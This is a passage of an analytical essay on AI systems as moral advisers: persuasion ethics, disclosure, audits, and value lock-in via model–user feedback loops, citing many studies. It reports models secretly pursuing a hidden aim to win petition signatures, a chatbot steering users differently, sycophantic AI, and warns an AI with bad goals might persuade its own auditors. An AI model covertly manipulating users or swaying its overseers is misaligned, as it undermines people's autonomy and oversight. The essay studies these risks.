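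Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with the means of influence. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, it should take this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. These rules would forbid most of what Teng and colleagues' chatbot did.

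An assistant that followed these rules perfectly would still influence people's values. An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic chose Western liberal values for Claude, centred on the autonomous individual. An honest adviser with those values might ask the technician what they think is right, while an equally honest adviser with other values might ask what they owe their colleagues.

Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave, and the company can revise the documents. In the petition experiments, leading models successfully carried out instructions to win signatures without revealing that aim, so published principles don't reliably stop a developer from giving a model a hidden purpose.

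### Disclosure, consent and outside audit

Persuaders seem to lose very little influence by being open. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy and found that the messages were no less persuasive when people were told that AI had written them. The open conversation in the basic-income experiment also worked far better than the quiet persuasion, although the quiet assistant had few chances to persuade. An adviser that states its aim might therefore work about as well as a secretive one, which would leave much less practical reason for secrecy.

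For the same reason, disclosure gives users only limited protection. If a warning doesn't reduce how much people change their minds, as happened with the biased writing assistants, then knowing about an influence doesn't help them resist it. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it lets people choose another adviser and lets critics examine the stated aim. To be useful, it would have to include that aim ("this assistant will encourage you to consider strangers") as well as the fact that an AI is speaking.

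Moral influence is more acceptable when the person has consented to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend would do better to find an honest way to help. The woman could also ask the friend in advance to remind her why she left, and people could likewise authorise an AI adviser to remind them of the reasons for their own decisions. But agreeing to a chatbot's terms of service or asking it to write a letter isn't consent to moral guidance.

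Requiring real consent would remove most of the effect on misuse risk, as with any voluntary programme. It would reduce the effect much less where the aim is to change how ordinary people vote or to help laboratory staff report accidents, since many of these people might welcome the help.

Limiting how an AI argues would also make it moderately less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a human debater's length and speed, its effect on opinions fell by about 30%, but people had far fewer claims to check and more time to think about each one. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a moral adviser, particularly if people remember arguments better when they have time to examine them, which the experiment didn't test.

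Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps its promises, but reading conversations wouldn't be enough. Each question from Teng and colleagues' chatbot might look sensible, and auditors would have to compare many conversations to discover that it stressed harm when talking to some people and excuses when talking to others. They would also need access to the hidden instructions and training goals, and experiments that measured people's views before and after they used the assistant.

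Such experiments would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of quiet persuasion's effect on views about basic income. Yet if the bell-curve example is right, raising everyone's readiness to harm strangers by that amount would increase the number of dangerous people by about 15%. Auditors would also have to repeat the test after major updates. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with bad goals might persuade the auditors themselves.

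Companies that serve the public could afford audits on this scale, and regulators could make them a condition of selling an assistant as a moral adviser. No regulator could impose such audits on a foreign intelligence service or a violent group running its own copy of a model. People would need other protection against these groups, such as having several independent advisers, so that no single adviser could change their views without another challenging it.

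## Whether AI moral guidance could lock in mistaken values

Having several independent advisers protects people only if the advisers sometimes disagree. If they all give much the same advice, even honest advisers could gradually remove the disagreement that helps a society discover its moral mistakes.

### How disagreement could disappear

Suppose 60% of people think it is acceptable for a country to threaten to destroy an enemy's cities to deter an attack, and 40% think it is wrong. Most of them consult one of a few AI models. (Conlon and Schwardmann's 2026 paper *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by that year.) Developers trained these models on largely the same texts, so the models give similar advice, which leans towards the majority view. This advice persuades some of the 40%. Their new opinion affects what they write and how they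 rate chatbots' answers, and developers use both to train the next models. Those models lean further towards the majority view, and people hear the case against such threats less and less often.

Some evidence suggests that advice would lean this way. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models largely agreed with people where people agreed with each other. Where people were divided, the models tended towards the majority opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Models also resemble each other. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that on one task, models agreed with each other several times more than with human readers.

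If 5% of the dissenters changed their minds each year and nobody joined them, the 40% would shrink to 14% after 20 years and 3% after 50. But if 1% of the majority also joined the dissenters each year, dissent would stop shrinking at about 17%. For lock-in to occur, opinion therefore has to drift towards one view, and new doubts have to stop arising from sources such as young people, foreign critics and unexpected events.

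### Why agreement could be dangerous

Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Better Futures* that these wrongs often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised for abolishing human sacrifice but still crucified people and kept slaves.

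Williams thinks it is naive to assume that the present generation is the first without such blind spots. People can also be badly wrong about many things, such as animals, prisons, abortion or global poverty. Someone who is 95% confident of being right on each of 15 independent questions should be only 46% confident of being right on all of them (0.95^15). Williams thinks even this figure is too high, because the real list is longer and some of the possible errors are more likely than 5%.

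Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a future could be badly flawed even if everyone in it approved of it. They imagine a rich, peaceful and free society that treats conscious digital beings as mere software. They suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors, so one serious failure can ruin the whole. If six factors each reach 80% of their best level, the result is only 26% of the best possible value.

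MacAskill wants to keep moral questions open. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he argues that it would be best to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. Humanity would then avoid making flawed values permanent, and no group would feel it had to install its own values before others did.

### How a mistake could become permanent

In the past, even the most entrenched moral views eventually changed. Rulers died, children didn't fully inherit their parents' values, and new technologies or foreign rivals upset the existing order. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, could prevent such changes.

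MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with a scenario in which one government dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes sure all military and police robots obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As newer systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of the founders and ask them what they meant.

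Such a government wouldn't need all this from the start. If it could hold power for 10 years, it could use that time to find a way to keep it for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If people can ignore a moral adviser, its advice alone is unlikely to make any view permanent. But the advice could influence which values are dominant when somebody builds institutions that can preserve them. Generational turnover is also one of the main sources of moral change, and it could have less effect if children grew up with the same advisers as their parents.

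Many people would count locking in mistaken values as a catastrophe in itself, because it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects even if it killed no one. *what is lock in* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "desired dystopia", in which people mistakenly want the world they have, though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Ord classes this as an existential catastrophe.

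Moral guidance could therefore replace one catastrophic risk with another. In the example from the first section, it reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10% to about 9.83%. If the catastrophe would end humanity and lock-in would halve the value of the future, an added lock-in risk of only about 0.4% would cancel that gain. This calculation covers only the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would accept a much higher risk of lock-in, because living under flawed values is usually far better than dying.

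### Evidence for a feedback loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of this process. It begins with a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements and consults the AI, which learns from everybody's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own estimates, so they count their own opinions twice. This makes them more confident, the AI learns from that confidence, and they treat its new answer as further independent evidence.

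Whether the group locks in a false answer depends on its size and on how much weight the people and the AI give each other's estimates. When N − 1 people consult the AI, it gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its estimate a weight of λ₂. The group locks in a false answer whenever (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1. Otherwise, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights are just above 0.1. With a million, weights just above 0.001 are enough, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

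The model shows that lock-in could happen without bad intentions. But the people in it never talk to each other or realise that the AI has been learning from them. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it applies to moral questions only if some moral views are truer than others.

Qiu and colleagues then used the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people. The simulated people started with differing opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the group's opinions. On each of four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the participants were all copies of one model and were told how much to trust the authority.

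Finally, the team examined about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the team followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

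Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who started using ChatGPT mainly for work might mention religion less often without having changed their mind about it.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a randomly chosen 55 use an AI model. The 27 people who had the AI write much of their essay were about 70% more likely to stay neutral. But they chose to rely on it heavily, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

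The team's test of editing avoids that problem. They had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and went in different directions, whereas all three models made larger changes in the same direction. Even when asked to correct the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, and a model changed this to not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

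Other research suggests that AI affects style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more alike but left the core content the same. Many earlier studies can't settle the question because, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out, they compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people.

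Conlon and Schwardmann provide better evidence by measuring choices. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much money to share with a stranger and how much to contribute to a common fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who got no advice. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI to push people further apart.

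This is reassuring about sycophancy, because the experiment included a group that received no advice, and flattery didn't drive people to extremes on average. The evidence on lock-in is more ambiguous. Conlon and Schwardmann think people converged because the AI gave them useful information, and in tasks with a correct answer it made them more accurate. People converged about as strongly in moral tasks, but those have no agreed answers to check against, so nobody can tell whether their choices improved.

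People's opinions can also converge without changing more than they otherwise would. In an experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with an AI before a group discussion. Their groups converged most during the discussion, but their individual opinions changed no more overall than those of other participants.

Several findings count against a runaway process. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappeared within ten months, and the effects of eight weeks of quiet persuasion didn't build up. People might also abandon moral AI. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people can adopt an AI that limits what they can do, so that others can trust them to cooperate. Adoption gives selfish people a material advantage,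 so their share of the population grows until eventually nobody uses the AI. Cooperation can survive if people can refuse to deal with each other. The model concerns AI that restricts its users rather than advising them, but it shows that using moral AI could reduce later demand for it.

There is reasonable evidence that AI makes people's choices somewhat more similar, but only weak evidence that models then learn from those choices and amplify the similarity.

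### Could AI speed up moral progress?

An AI adviser could also introduce people to arguments they would never otherwise have heard. Early opponents of slavery spent decades trying to reach a public that mostly ignored them. An AI system could have explained their case to anyone who asked whether it was wrong to buy sugar, and asked slaveholders who professed the equality of souls how they justified owning other people. MacAskill thinks slavery might have lasted much longer without those campaigners, so spreading a neglected argument sooner could matter a great deal.

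An AI system trained on opinion in 1700 might have defended slavery. *ProgressGym* (2024) offers a way to study this problem, using 18 language models and texts from nine centuries. It tests whether methods of training AI can follow changes in moral values, predict the next change, and manage how people's values and the AI's influence each other. But the next change could be for the worse. A system that learned only the direction of change in Germany in the 1930s would have predicted more persecution.

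Doing nothing wouldn't prevent lock-in either. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's argument that dominant cultures tend to entrench themselves and that the world increasingly consists of cultures that are good at this. The economist Robin Hanson objects there to MacAskill's remedy, which would let a central power halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson's worry is reasonable, because a power that could stop others from entrenching their values would be well placed to entrench its own.

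AI may also be able to speed up moral progress only so much. Stefan Torges summarises an essay for Forethought with the line "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Someone can learn the arguments against eating meat in an afternoon but may need years to stop wanting to eat it.

Whether AI helps or hinders moral progress probably depends on which arguments it raises. An assistant that gives the usual answer makes dissent rarer, while one that regularly presents the best case against that answer could prevent lock-in by continuing to raise new doubts.

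### Safeguards

Competition between advisers is the most obvious safeguard, and Volkman and Gabriels's team of AI sages would bring some of it into a single conversation. Competition works only if the advisers make different mistakes. If five advisers each had an independent 20% chance of missing a moral wrong, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. If they had all learned the same blind spot from the same texts, all five would miss it 20% of the time, and consulting five would be no better than consulting one. For real variety, advisers from different companies would also need different training texts and different people judging their answers. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also warns that extra assistants can distract or overload people.

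Advisers could also say how uncertain they are. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes AI systems that can represent several ideas of a good life and reason about the trade-offs without settling on one. This looks feasible, since *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that prompting models to consider a wider range of values brought them substantially closer to the variety of human judgement. But a system that only reproduced the disagreements of its time would have given opponents of slavery very little space in 1700. Constant hedging could also reduce dissent by leading people to abandon unpopular convictions without forming new ones, much as heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study wrote neutral essays.

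A limit on how far AI guidance may shift a population's views would address the danger more directly. The closest thing to a standard for such a limit is *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares how people's views change after talking to an AI with how they change in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue with each other. If the AI moved opinion much further than those discussions did, or in a different direction, its developer would have a reason to investigate. A strict limit would slow good changes as well as bad ones, so it seems better to use the limit to prompt an investigation than to block further change.

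The last safeguard is regular revision. Williams recommends treating the search for moral mistakes as urgent and keeping enough resources and flexibility to correct them quickly. A developer could publish its AI adviser's values, let them expire after a few years, and require a new justification for each one. But reviewers who relied on people the adviser had already influenced might only confirm its mistakes. They would need to hear from people who had rarely used it and from critics in other countries.

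MacAskill suggests committing to a process for making decisions instead of to a particular outcome. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which established such a process and left room for experiment. This approach favors openness, which is itself a value, so it isn't neutral. Someone who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it is tyranny, may not want the question kept open. Still, if the process allows for its own correction, a mistake in it is less dangerous than a mistake in a rule that can't be corrected.

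### A few shared prohibitions

All these safeguards preserve disagreement, but misuse risk falls substantially only if nearly everyone agrees on a few things, such as that releasing a deadly virus is wrong. Even if only 1% of people saw nothing wrong with doing so, society would be very unsafe.

One possible answer is to seek agreement only on a short list of prohibitions and leave everything else open. The list might forbid making a pandemic, starting a nuclear war and helping anyone seize permanent, unchecked power. The last rule would help protect against lock-in. A short list is also much less likely to contain a mistake. Someone who is 99.9% confident of each of these three prohibitions can be about 99.7% confident of them all, compared with 46% for Williams's 15 questions. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill similarly favours giving AI broad, uncontroversial concerns for others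 rather than having it promote a particular moral view.

Even a short list of moral norms needs interpretation. Most people agree that nobody should start a nuclear war, but in the earlier example they disagreed about whether a country may threaten one. An AI adviser that interpreted the ban as covering threats would settle that dispute for everyone. MacAskill warns in the Forethought essay that a worldwide commitment to minimal moral norms could lead to more thorough lock-in over time. For example, an authority with the power to search every laboratory for viruses could later use that power to search for forbidden books.

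Prohibitions are safer if they apply to actions and not to opinions. An assistant can refuse to help make a virus and still discuss whether the ban is too broad. The permanent prohibitions Persson and Savulescu suggested for the God machine would deliberately lock in values. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better model because nearly every country has joined it, governments meet regularly to review it, and members may withdraw. But the Soviet Union secretly continued and expanded its biological weapons programme after joining, so even a widely accepted prohibition needs inspection.

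A minimal list would therefore avoid most of the danger of lock-in, but it would give up much of the hoped-for benefit. Almost everyone already thinks it is wrong to start a pandemic, and the few who disagree are the hardest to persuade. Ordinary people's morals matter more on questions such as how much to sacrifice for future generations or whether to rely on nuclear threats. Decent people disagree on those questions, and an adviser that brought everyone to the same answer could make a serious mistake much harder to discover.
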